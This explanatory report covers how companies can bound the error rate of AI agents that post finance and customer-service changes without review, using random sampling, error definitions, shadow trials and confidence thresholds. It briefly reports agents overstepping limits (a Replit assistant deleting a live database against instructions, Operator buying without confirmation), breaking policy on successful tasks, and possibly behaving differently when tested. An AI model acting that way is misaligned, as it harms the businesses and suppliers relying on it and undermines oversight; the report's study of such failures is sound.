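# Bounding the error rate of AI agents that change business systems without human review

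## AI agents that change business records, and what a bound on their error rate means

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) to choose its own steps, which it carries out through other systems. Companies have begun to give agents clerical work in finance and customer service, such as assigning account codes to invoices, granting refunds, correcting customer records, and matching bank statements against the books. In some of these uses, nobody approves the agent's work before it takes effect, so the company needs another way to find out how often the agent makes mistakes.

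The company wants to know the agent's error rate, meaning the share of the agent's changes, in a stated population and period, that were wrong by a stated definition. A change is one write to a business system, such as a posted entry or an edited field, and the population is all the changes the company makes a claim about. The company could find the exact rate only by checking every change, which would use up most of the labour the agent saves. It can instead check a random sample and calculate an upper bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with what the checkers found, at a stated level of confidence. The calculation takes one line, but the things it depends on take much more effort, starting with a definition of a wrong change that two checkers would apply in the same way.

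### Agents and fixed rules

Businesses automated bookkeeping long before language models existed, mostly with fixed rules that assign charges with a given property to a given account. Ramp sells company payment cards and software that accounts for the spending on them. Its *The end of manual accounting* gives the example of a rule that books every Hilton charge to travel, which fails when an employee takes a client to dinner at the hotel. An agent can instead choose the account based on the receipt, the employee's note and how the company has recorded client dinners before.

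Because of this flexibility, an agent's error rate has to be measured. An accountant can predict a fixed rule's mistakes by reading the rule, and can see that the Hilton rule will misbook the dinner and every later one. No comparable text exists for an agent. Its choice depends on the wording of the receipt, its instructions and the version of the underlying model, and it may put two nearly identical charges in different accounts.

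Products on the market usually mix the two methods. In *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*, Ramp's engineers describe adding dollar limits, vendor blocklists and category restrictions on top of the agent's judgement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that "agent" has no agreed definition, and uses the word for any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or calling other software. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) distinguishes a single agent from a workflow of several. A single agent might perform a three-way match, which compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. In the workflow, an orchestrating agent assigns the matching, the research into discrepancies and the messages to the vendor to specialised agents. KPMG warns that an error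 in one task can then spread to the next, because there may be no agent assigned to check another's output.

Whatever their architecture, these agents make many small changes to records. For an invoice, an agent may fill in the vendor, business unit, currency, date and ledger account. Deloitte's *Hands off the task, eyes on the outcome* lists these fields in its account of an invoice-processing project at an unnamed consumer products company. A refund agent posts a credit and updates the order. An agent that maintains customer records replaces an old address or merges two entries for the same person, and a reconciliation agent links a line on the bank statement to the bill it paid. Most of these changes matter little individually, but an edit to a supplier's bank details can send the next payment to the wrong recipient.

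### Deployments in which nobody approves each change

One well-documented case is Ramp, where managers used to decide whether an employee's expense met company policy. An agent built on a language model now compares the expense with the written policy and returns "approve", "reject" or "needs review". Ramp reports that the agent fully handles more than 65% of the company's internal approvals. Ramp first let the agent make suggestions, then let it act on some expenses, and later widened its authority. A cautious customer can require a person to review every expense above $50, while Ramp itself often asks for human review only when the agent finds an expense suspicious.

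A second Ramp product, the Accounting Agent, writes to the books directly. It launched in February 2026, according to CFOtech's *Ramp unveils AI Accounting Agent to speed month-end close* (2026). Ramp's guide for administrators describes how a transaction can be processed without anyone touching it. After a card charge clears, the software fills in the accounting fields where it has high confidence, unless an employee, an administrator or a fixed rule has already filled them. It then marks the charge "ready" if the receipt and memo are in order, the required fields are complete, the expense is within policy and the coding is high-confidence. Once a charge is ready, the software no longer revises its coding, even if new information arrives. At midnight Eastern Time, a separate process begins sending the ready charges to the customer's main accounting system. The customer has to switch on both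 the marking and the nightly transfer.

Xero, which makes accounting software for small businesses, offers something similar for bank reconciliation. Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026) reports that the feature, still in beta, had automatically reconciled more than 100 million transactions by August 2026. The software reconciles transactions when its confidence is high and leaves the rest to the user, who can also review and reverse its work afterwards. Neither Xero nor Ramp, for its Accounting Agent, says that a language model makes these choices, so the two products fit the definition of an agent less clearly than Ramp's expense approver does, but they raise the same measurement problem.

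Ramp reports an accuracy of 98%, the share of transactions marked ready that customers then transferred without any later change. Xero's *The first pass, done. The final say, yours* reports about 96%, the share of automatically reconciled lines that users did not correct, averaged over three months to July 2026. Under either definition, a wrong entry that nobody opened counts as accurate. Users may also let errors through in entries they do check. Ramp's engineers found that finance teams frequently approve reasonable expenses that do not quite meet policy. The published figures therefore set no upper bound on the error rates, though they imply lower bounds of roughly 2% for Ramp and 4% for Xero if users' corrections mostly fix real mistakes.

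AI agents that change business systems without human review are not yet the norm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey with case studies, found that 68% of deployed agents run fewer than 10 steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% run fewer than 5. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions an agent takes through other software) by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These percentages are rough because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and could not see any later review in customers' own systems. About half of the calls came from software engineering and only a few percent from finance.

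### Checking before a change takes effect, and checking afterwards

PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* describes an AI agent from Coupa, a seller of purchasing and payment software, that assembled 14 batches of payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production. A person or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves, so an approver who spots a wrong payment can stop it.

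That arrangement works for 14 batches, but much less well for small changes. Suppose a company's accounts-payable agent makes 50,000 changes a week by coding invoices, editing supplier records and posting reconciliations. If a person spent one minute approving each change, approval would take about 833 hours a week, or about 21 people working full time. So the company lets the changes take effect immediately, and its staff later check 300 of the week's changes, chosen at random. At ten minutes each, the checks take 50 hours.

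Checking afterwards serves a different purpose from approval. The company checks 300 changes to learn about the 49,700 it leaves unchecked. The sample is nearly useless for catching individual mistakes because it covers only 0.6% of the total. If 500 of the week's changes were wrong, the checkers would expect to find three of them.

Vendors' descriptions often don't clearly distinguish between the two kinds of checking. Deloitte reports a "touchless" processing rate of 92% for its client's invoices but also mentions that people review and verify the agent's recommendations, so it is unclear how many invoices went through without approval. Tipalti, another vendor of finance software, lets each customer decide which activities its accounts-payable agent performs alone and which need a person's approval, so knowing which product a customer uses is not enough to tell whether the agent works without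 review.

### Estimate and upper bound

Suppose the staff check their 300 changes and find all of them correct. The estimated error rate, the best single guess from the sample, is 0 divided by 300, or 0%. Ten checks with no errors would have given the same estimate, so the estimate alone doesn't show how many changes were checked. A reader who takes "0%" at face value will conclude that the agent makes no mistakes.

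The upper bound answers a more cautious question: how high could the error rate be before a clean sample became implausible? Call the true error rate p. A change drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, and n such changes are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

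With n = 300 the bound is 0.99%. With n = 10 it is 26%, although the estimate is 0% in both cases.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well once n exceeds about 30; at n = 30 it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%. The rule applies only to samples with no errors. A sample that contains an error needs a longer formula and gives a higher bound.

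For the accounts-payable agent, 3/300 is 1%, and 1% of 50,000 is 500. After a week in which the checkers found nothing wrong, the company still cannot exclude, at 95% confidence, that the agent made about 500 wrong changes. The true number may be far lower, even zero. Lower error rates make a clean sample more likely, as the formula shows when applied to several possible rates:

| True error rate | Wrong changes a week | Chance that 300 random checks find none |
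|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 74% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 22% |
| 1% | 500 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.2% |

An agent that made 100 wrong changes every week would pass the check with a spotless record more often than not.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the errors in it are independent. In a random sample, every change in the population is equally likely to be selected. If checkers favor invoices that are easy to look up, the bound holds only for those invoices. Errors are independent if finding one does not make the next more likely. This assumption fails if checkers draw whole batches and a single misreading has spoiled every entry in a batch.

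### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method succeeds. If the company draws a new sample and calculates a bound every week, using the longer formula when the sample contains errors, then in the long run at least 95% of those bounds will be at or above the true error rate for their week.

The 95% is not the probability that this week's error rate is below 1%, though people often read it that way. If the agent's true error rate is always 1.5%, the 300 checks will find no errors in about one week in 93. The company will then announce a bound of 1%, and the announcement will be false every time. To state a probability for a particular week, the company would also have to include what it believed about the agent before it looked at the sample, based on earlier weeks or testing. Someone who started by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would get almost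 the same 1% bound, but a different starting belief can change the bound considerably. The 95% is also not the share of changes that are correct, which is 100% in a sample of 300 with no errors.

### How many clean checks a lower bound needs

If 500 possible errors a week are too many, the company can lower the bound by checking more changes. Under the rule of three, a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many checks. A bound of 0.1%, or 50 wrong changes a week, requires about 3,000 checks that find no errors. A bound of 0.01%, or five wrong changes a week, requires about 30,000, which is 60% of the agent's weekly changes. A sample that large gives a somewhat tighter bound than the rule does, because the rule assumes an unlimited number of changes, but staff would still be redoing most of the agent's work.

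Larger samples are also less likely to be free of errors. An agent that averages one mistake per 3,000 changes has an error rate of 0.033%, well under 0.1%, but a random sample of 3,000 of its changes would contain no errors only about 37% of the time. An agent will reliably produce the error-free sample needed to establish a bound only if its true error rate is considerably lower than that bound.

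The company could instead add up its weekly samples. At 300 a week, it would reach 3,000 error-free checks in ten weeks and 30,000 in a little under two years, if it found no errors. The bound would then apply to the average error rate over that whole period, so an agent that ran well for most of two years and badly in the last month could still satisfy it.

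## Deciding what counts as an error and how many can be tolerated

The company's 1% bound depends on a checker's judgment that each of the 300 sampled changes was right. Another checker with different standards might have rejected ten of them. An error rate therefore has no meaning until the company specifies the unit it counts, the definition of an error and the period the rate covers. Clinical researchers have compared their databases with source documents for decades, and Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) report in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* that differences in counting alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more.

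### Fields, changes, tasks and money

Suppose the accounts-payable agent makes 100 wrong changes in a week. For simplicity, suppose also that every change fills five fields, each wrong change has one wrong field, and each task, such as reconciling one supplier's monthly statement, consists of 40 changes. The week's changes involve $20 million, and the wrong ones average $50 each.

| Unit | Total in the week | Wrong | Error rate |
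|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 250,000 | 100 | 0.04% |
| Change | 50,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Task | 1,250 | about 96 | 7.7% |
| Money | $20 million | $5,000 | 0.025% |

The task figure assumes that errors are independent. Each change is then right with probability 0.998, and a task is free of errors only if all 40 of its changes are right:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^40 = 0.077

By the same conversion, the company's upper bound, an error rate of 1% per change, would mean at least one error in 33% of tasks.

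Errors tend to cluster. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) describes a malaria study in which two clerks typed the same paper forms without seeing each other's work. The clerks disagreed on 0.84% of 5.5 million data points, and 27% of the 6,459 participants had at least one disagreement in their records. Each participant had about 847 data points, so if the disagreements had been independent, almost every participant would have had at least one. Instead, the affected participants averaged 26 each.

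If the accounts-payable agent makes 100 wrong changes, they could spoil as few as three tasks or as many as 100, depending on how they cluster. To estimate its task error rate, a company should draw whole tasks at random and check every change in them.

The money rate is the least stable of the four. If one of the 100 wrong changes involved a $400,000 invoice, the rate would rise from 0.025% to 2%. It also leaves out errors that have no dollar amount, such as a wrong supplier address. The change is the most practical unit for the company because the agent's work is already divided into changes, but a supplier whose statement doesn't balance will care whether the whole task was done correctly.

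The company must also carefully choose the period over which it measures the error rate, because the work in a week that includes the month-end close differs from the work in a quiet week. It must then decide when to judge each change. An agent may code an invoice correctly from the documents it has, but the coding may look wrong two days later, when a credit note arrives. An agent may also make a mistake and fix it within the hour.

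### Kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong value, such as when the agent reads $1,540 as $1,450 or books a client dinner to travel. The agent can also enter the right value in the wrong record. If it confuses two suppliers with similar names and posts an invoice to the wrong one, the amount still matches the invoice and the ledger total is correct, so a checker who compares only amounts will miss the error.

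An unauthorised change is one that the agent had no permission to make, even if the new value is accurate. An agent told only to code an invoice might also update the supplier's payment terms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases: an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

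An agent can also reach the right result while breaking a rule. Suppose company policy requires calling a supplier before changing its bank details. The agent skips the call, and the new account turns out to be genuine. The record is correct, but skipping the call would also have let a fraudster's account through.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for policy violations in tasks scored as successes by τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. They ran three language models as agents and had one of them, GPT-5, judge the transcripts against the company's policy. GPT-5 found violations in 27% to 78% of the successful tasks. These figures overstate the problem for a company that cares only about its records, because they include false statements to customers. They also depend on GPT-5's reading of the policy.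 Even so, they show that checking only the final result can miss many violations.

A company has to choose whether to count a correct result reached by a forbidden route as an error. Auditors distinguish a broken control from a wrong payment. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in audits of listed companies, a payment without evidence of the required approval is a deviation from a control, although the payment itself may be properly authorised and recorded. The US government includes rule-breaking in its headline figure for improper payments. The Department of War's *Commercial Pay*, which covers payments to military suppliers, puts improper and undocumented payments at about 0.6% of the money paid in the 2025 fiscal year. More than half of that money went to the right recipient in the right amount, but the payments broke a statute or regulation. Without them, the rate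 would be about 0.3%. The accounts-payable company would do best to count forbidden routes separately, so that readers can see the error rate with and without them.

### Changes the agent should have made

The agent can also fail to act. If an invoice arrives and the agent never codes it, there is no change for a checker to mark as wrong. The agent could ignore a tenth of all invoices and still pass a check of 300 random changes.

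The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which publishes a framework for internal control, gives an example called "The Vanishing Accrual" in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). An accounting team used generative AI to automatically record accruals, which are expenses for things a company has received but not yet been invoiced for. The software relied on the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the software did not detect the switch and failed to record the monthly accrual.

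Staff discovered the missing accrual during the month-end variance analysis. The omission lengthened the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changed billing patterns, a controller's review of the accrual logic at every close, and variance thresholds that trigger an investigation. A random sample of recorded accruals of any size would have missed the error, because the accrual had not been recorded.

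To find omissions, the company needs a second population: the cases that called for action. The PCAOB standard uses the same approach. An auditor looking for purchases missing from accounts payable might sample later cash payments and trace them back, and one looking for missing sales might start from shipping documents. The accounts-payable company could draw cases from its incoming invoices, supplier requests and bank lines, and check whether the agent dealt with each one.

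This list must come from somewhere other than the agent. If the agent reads the mailbox and logs the invoices it finds, an invoice it overlooks will also be missing from the log. The list must also match the kind of omission. In the Vanishing Accrual, a list of incoming invoices would not have revealed the omission because no invoice had arrived. The company would have needed a list of suppliers under contract or of goods and services received.

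The omission rate is the share of cases needing action that the agent did not handle by a deadline. The deadline matters because an invoice the agent has not coded on Friday may still be coded on Monday. Suppose 20,000 cases a week need action. If staff check 300 of them and find that the agent handled them all, the upper bound on the omission rate is again about 1%, or 200 missed cases a week. If a case takes as long to check as a change, this second sample doubles the checking work.

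### Severity classes and tolerable rates

A single tolerable rate (the highest error rate the company has decided in advance to accept) would count a miscoded taxi fare the same as a redirected payment. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, then multiply the average weight by the share of tasks with a violation. Four minor violations therefore equal one severe one, but in accounts payable a severe error can do thousands of times as much harm as a minor one. The researchers leave this score out of their overall reliability average because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures. A company can avoid these problems by sorting errors into classes and setting a tolerable rate for each.

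The harm an error does, and whether it can be undone, depend partly on how long it stays hidden. A wrong department code takes a few minutes to fix if someone notices it that week, but does much more harm if it has already affected next year's budget. Restoring a supplier's old bank details takes seconds, but it doesn't recover a payment that has already been sent. The company should also consider who bears the harm. It can weigh its own correction costs against the labour it saves, but a small supplier whose payment goes to the wrong account gets no share of those savings.

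For errors whose costs the company bears itself, it can calculate a tolerable rate from the loss it is willing to accept:

tolerable rate = accepted weekly loss ÷ (changes per week × cost per error)

Suppose a company's agent makes 50,000 changes a week, and the company accepts a loss of $5,000 a week from each class of error. Minor errors, such as a wrong department code, cost $5 each to fix, so the tolerable rate is 5,000 ÷ (50,000 × 5), or 2%. Serious errors, such as a duplicate posting or a wrong amount, cost an average of $100 each in recovery work and late fees, so the tolerable rate is 0.1%. To confirm that the agent meets the 0.1% limit, the company would need ten weeks of samples without a serious error.

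The formula gives a poor answer for severe errors. If 200 of the week's changes edit suppliers' bank details and a wrong edit costs $40,000, the same $5,000 would permit one such error every eight weeks, which few finance directors or suppliers would accept. The 300 random checks couldn't confirm that rate either, because they would include only one or two edits to bank details. The company can instead set the tolerable number at zero, meaning that after one confirmed error the agent loses its authority to edit bank details until someone has found the cause. No sample can prove that the true rate is zero, so the company also needs ways to limit the damage.

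Figures from auditing are a poor substitute for this exercise. The PCAOB standard mentions tolerable rates of 5% and 10%, but these concern skipped control steps, most of which leave the accounts correct. For the accounts-payable agent, a 5% error rate would mean 2,500 wrong changes a week.

### How often people make mistakes

The obvious benchmark for an agent's error rate is that of the clerks who did the work before. Garza and colleagues pooled results from clinical studies published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% of fields when one person typed values from a form, and 0.14% when two people typed them independently and a third resolved the differences. It rose to 6.57% when staff had to read a patient's file and pick out the relevant values. Accounts-payable work includes both kinds of task, since a clerk copies the amount from the invoice but has to interpret the purchase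 to choose an account. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.29% per field means that about 1.4% of five-field entries contain at least one error.

The Department of War's payments are a closer match in subject. Its staff pay suppliers after a three-way match, and reviewers later examine a sample. The department estimated that improper and undocumented payments made up 0.04% of the money (±0.04 percentage points) in fiscal year 2024 and about 0.6% (±0.42) in 2025. It attributed the 2024 overpayments mainly to human input error. In 2025 the main causes included the handling of credits on invoices and the department's practice of deliberately paying less than the full amount of some invoices. These rates reflect a process with several checks, including a contract review by technicians before payment and a second review of any payment above $1 million. The clerks' own error rate before those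 checks was presumably higher.

Using the human error rate as the standard can be justified because the company already tolerates that rate. If clerks miscode 2% of invoices and an agent miscodes 1%, a company that rejects the agent keeps the less accurate process. Using the human rate also avoids requiring the agent to be perfect when accounts departments are not.

However, an agent can do more harm than people do at the same error rate. An agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout may repeat the mistake on every invoice from that supplier within minutes, whereas several clerks might have made different choices and talked about them. Harm also depends on volume. The Department of War's appraisal standards allow a payment technician five errors a quarter, while the accounts-payable agent would make 1,300 at an error rate of 0.2%. The human error rate may also never have been acceptable,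 since perhaps nobody had measured it.

Another weakness is that a limit based on the latest result can't be used to judge whether that result is good enough. The department declared the 0.04% it had measured in 2024 to be its tolerable rate, on the grounds that a lower one would disproportionately increase other risks. A year later the measured rate was more than ten times as high, and the department set a reduction target of 0.55%.

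The human error rate works best as a ceiling for the agent's minor errors, provided the company measures it on its own clerks' work and defines errors the same way for both. The company should measure it before the clerks move to other jobs, and on a large enough sample, because three errors in 300 entries would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The clerks' record is a weak guide for severe errors, because even a long period without one may be luck.

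### A definition sheet for the accounts-payable agent

The company can write its decisions on one page before it draws the first sample. The figures below continue the invented example.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Population | Every write by the agent to the ledger, supplier records and bank reconciliation; about 50,000 a week |
| Unit | One change; a change with several wrong fields is one error, in the class of the worst |
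| Period | Monday to Sunday |
| Time of judgement | The change as it stood at midnight on the day the agent made it, or when a payment first relied on it, if earlier |
| Right | Agrees with the documents available to the agent at the time and with the accounting manual; where the manual allows two accounts, either is right |
| Error | Wrong value, wrong record or unauthorised change |
| Forbidden route | Right result, but the agent skipped a required step; separate count, with a class based on the harm the step guards against |
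| Omission | No action and no referral to a person within two working days; separate sample from about 20,000 cases a week, listed from the mail server, bank feed, goods-received log and supplier contracts |
| Minor error | Internal effect only, about $5 to fix; tolerable rate 2% of changes, or 1,000 a week |
| Serious error | Wrong amount, wrong supplier or duplicate posting, about $100; tolerable rate 0.1% of changes, or 50 a week |
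| Severe error | Wrong or unauthorised bank details; none tolerable, and one confirmed case suspends the agent's authority to edit them |
| Tolerable omissions | 1% of cases, or 200 a week |
| Human baseline | 27 minor errors in 1,200 clerk entries (2.25%) from the quarter before the agent started, under the same definitions |

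## Testing the agent and choosing which changes it may make alone

Once the company has defined what counts as an error, it can test the agent before letting it change live records. It can run the agent on old cases, then alongside its staff. The results show how often the agent is wrong and whether the company can recognise doubtful changes in advance and send them to a person.

### Past cases with known answers

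A test set is a collection of past cases for which the company knows the right answer. For the accounts-payable agent, a case might consist of an invoice, the purchase order, the supplier's record and the entry that the accounting manual requires. The company gives the agent everything except the entry, in a copy of its accounting system, and compares the agent's entry with the correct one. The copy must show the system as it stood before a clerk posted the invoice, because otherwise the agent can look up the answer.

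The ledger has thousands of ready-made answers, but the company's clerks made minor errors in 2.25% of their entries. If nobody corrected these errors, an agent that coded every invoice perfectly would appear to be wrong on about one in 44, and an agent that copied the clerks, mistakes included, would get a perfect score. An accountant therefore has to recheck the answers before the company relies on them.

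A random sample of past invoices gives a fair estimate of the average error rate but may contain very few difficult ones. COSO describes a legal team that used generative AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The software was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. In another COSO example, the software recorded "no discount" for a contract that granted one because the supplier had used a new template. The accounts-payable company could test extra scanned invoices, credit notes and first invoices from new suppliers, but it should report those results separately because mixing them into the random sample would distort the average.

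The company also has to hide some test cases from the people who build the agent. They will study its mistakes on the other cases and rewrite its instructions until the mistakes disappear. This improves the agent, but afterwards only its score on the hidden cases can measure how well it handles new work.

### Running each case more than once

A language model can treat the same case differently each time, so one correct run doesn't prove that the agent will handle it reliably. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^k (read "pass to the power k"), the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which rises as k increases while pass^k falls.

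If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. At a 99% success rate, pass^8 is 92%, and at 99.9% it is 99.2%.

Two agents with the same average success rate over many tasks can behave very differently. One might succeed 90% of the time on every task, which gives the pass^8 of 43% above. Another might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest, so its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. The second agent is easier to manage because the company can find out which invoices it fails on and give those to a clerk.

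Testers estimate pass^k for one task by running it n times and calculating what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes. Suppose the agent codes an invoice correctly in four of five runs. The five runs form ten possible groups of three, and four of those groups contain no failure, so the estimated pass^3 is 40%. Testers then average the estimates over all tasks.

The company's weekly error rate depends on the agent's average success rate, because the agent normally handles each invoice once. Repeated runs help explain the errors, but they can't replace new cases. Running 100 invoices ten times each reveals much less about the next 50,000 changes than running 1,000 different invoices once.

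Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on simulated airline customer service from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as searching the web and reading files. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where the settings allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, on each tool call.

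Outcome consistency is measured by giving each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

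Most models coped well with faults and changed formats, but several did noticeably worse, mainly on GAIA, when the researchers reworded the instructions. This matters for accounts payable because suppliers phrase the same request in many ways. The researchers also used a language model to check for broken rules in the customer-service tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, though the recent models broke fewer rules overall.

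### Shadow running

In shadow running, staff keep doing the work while the agent processes the same incoming cases. The software stores the agent's proposed changes without carrying them out, and the company compares them with what the staff did. Because shadow running uses current cases, such as this month's invoices, it can reveal problems that an older test set misses. COSO recommends similar side-by-side trials. In one of its examples, a legal department tries its contract tool on each new type of clause before using the tool in production. In another, people compare a retrained expense-monitoring model with the previous version, and the control's owner and the reviewers must both approve the switch.

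Suppose the accounts-payable agent shadows the clerks on 2,000 changes and disagrees with them on 70. An accountant examines the 70 and finds that the agent was wrong in 24, the clerks were wrong in 38, and the accounting manual allowed both answers in the remaining eight. The agent's measured error rate is therefore 1.2%, but it would have been 3.5% if the company had assumed the clerks were always right.

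That figure is still too low if the agent and the clerks sometimes make the same mistake, which is likely if the agent's instructions draw on the clerks' past entries. To account for this, the accountant can check a random 300 of the 1,930 changes on which they agreed. If all 300 are right, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 1% of the 1,930, or 19 more errors. The agent could then have been wrong on up to 43 of the 2,000 changes, or 2.2%.

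Clerks should finish their own entry before seeing the agent's proposal, since they may otherwise adopt it. The trial should also include a month-end close.

Even a careful trial differs from live operation, because the agent's mistakes in a trial don't affect its later work. If a live agent wrongly merges two suppliers' records, it will use the merged record for the next invoice and may get that one wrong too. In shadow running, the clerks' correct version is back in place before the next invoice arrives.

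### Why a benchmark score does not bound the error rate

Choosing a model with a high score on a public benchmark would not save the company this effort, because the benchmark contains different cases. τ-bench tests whether an agent can change a flight booking according to an airline's policy. A high score on it is weak evidence that the agent would correctly code a client dinner under this company's accounting manual.

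Benchmarks are also small. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Even if the company's invoices resembled airline bookings, an agent that completed all 26 tasks would have an upper bound of 11% on its error rate. Completing all 165 GAIA tasks would lower the bound only to 1.8%.

Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the original 50 tasks, and removing those left the 26. Models scored significantly better on the 26 than on the full set. Many also looked better calibrated, because a model that solves a task confidently appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

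Expert review doesn't reliably prevent such errors. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject specialists had reviewed in several rounds. The audit found 12 defects, all of which the creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions asked for drugs in chemical notation, but the scoring program checked for their ordinary names, so it would have marked a correct answer wrong. On BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, specialists had re-examined 50 tasks and revised 17 of them. The language models together found 20 of the 24 problems behind those revisions, and auditing the 50 tasks cost less than $15. These were scientific tasks, so the same error rate may not apply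 to a company's invoice answers, but a cheap automated audit of the test set could be worthwhile before an accountant rechecks it.

Errors in a test set's answer key matter more as the agent improves. If 2% of the answers are wrong, they barely affect a comparison between agents that succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but they make it impossible to tell whether an agent meets an error limit of 0.5%.

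Much of the research on agents takes place at those lower levels of success. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,280 recorded attempts at tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and the agents succeeded in 48% of them. The attempts came from a mixture of agents, so 48% isn't the best agent's score. An improvement from 50% to 80% on a benchmark is very weak evidence of whether an agent will get 99% or 99.9% of routine invoices right, because the remaining failures may have quite different causes. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than in live work.

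### Letting the agent act alone above a threshold

The company's own tests may show that the agent handles most changes well enough, but not all. The company can then give each proposed change a confidence score and set a threshold. The agent makes the changes that score above the threshold and refers the rest to a person.

COSO gives an example of this arrangement for reconciliations. An agent posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company must log the evidence, sample the results afterwards and watch for changes in the model's behaviour. COSO lists "threshold creep" as a risk of automated posting, where the company gradually lowers the threshold until the agent does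 too much alone. The company tolerates no errors in edits to suppliers' bank details, so it could treat every such edit as a policy exception and send it to a person whatever its score.

The example doesn't show how to validate a threshold. ClueBot NG, a program that has removed vandalism from the English-language Wikipedia since 2010, shows one way to do it. It uses machine-learning methods older than today's language models to give each edit a score between 0 and 1, and it reverts edits above a threshold without asking anyone. According to the program's page on Wikipedia, its operators choose a maximum false-positive rate, which is the share of good edits that the program may wrongly revert. Software then finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit, using edits that weren't used in training. The operators lowered the limit from 0.25% to 0.1% to revert fewer good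 edits, which reduced the share of vandalism caught from about 55% to about 40%.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that the program reverts 0.1% of good edits, but the share of its reverts that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism, and the program reverts 200 of those along with about 10 of the 9,500 good edits. Nearly 5% of its 210 reverts are then mistakes. Wikipedia's operators have good reason to limit the false-positive rate, because doing so limits the harm to honest editors. But the accounts-payable company's limits apply to the agent's changes, so the company must choose the threshold by the error rate among the changes the agent would make alone.

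### Calculating a threshold that meets an error budget

Suppose the company wants no more than 0.5% of the invoice codings that the agent posts alone to be wrong. It takes a random set of past cases that nobody used to build the agent, called held-out cases. It runs the agent on each one and records the confidence score and whether the proposed change was right. For each threshold it considers, the company counts the errors among the cases that score at or above it, because the agent would have handled those alone. It uses that count to calculate an upper bound on the error rate. The company picks the lowest threshold whose bound is no more than 0.5%, because a lower threshold leaves fewer changes for people to review.

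If the company has fixed one threshold in advance and finds no errors above it, the zero-error bound gives the number of cases it needs:

(1 − 0.005)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ 598

All 598 cases must lie above the threshold. If only 60% of held-out cases do, the company needs about 1,000 in total. If the agent made one error above the threshold, the company would need about 950 cases above it instead of 598.

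Testing several thresholds also raises the chance of choosing an unsuitable one. A threshold that doesn't meet the budget has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company will pick from those that passed. If it tests ten thresholds and the results are independent, the chance that at least one unsuitable threshold passes could reach 40%. The actual chance is lower because the same cases count towards several thresholds, but it can still be well above 5%.

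The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy in statistics, divides the permitted 5% by the number of attempts. Each of the ten thresholds must then pass at 99.5% confidence:

(1 − 0.005)^n ≤ 0.005, and therefore n ≈ 1,057

So trying ten thresholds instead of one raises the number of clean cases needed by about 77%. The next table gives invented results for 3,000 held-out cases. It omits five lower thresholds, which also failed.

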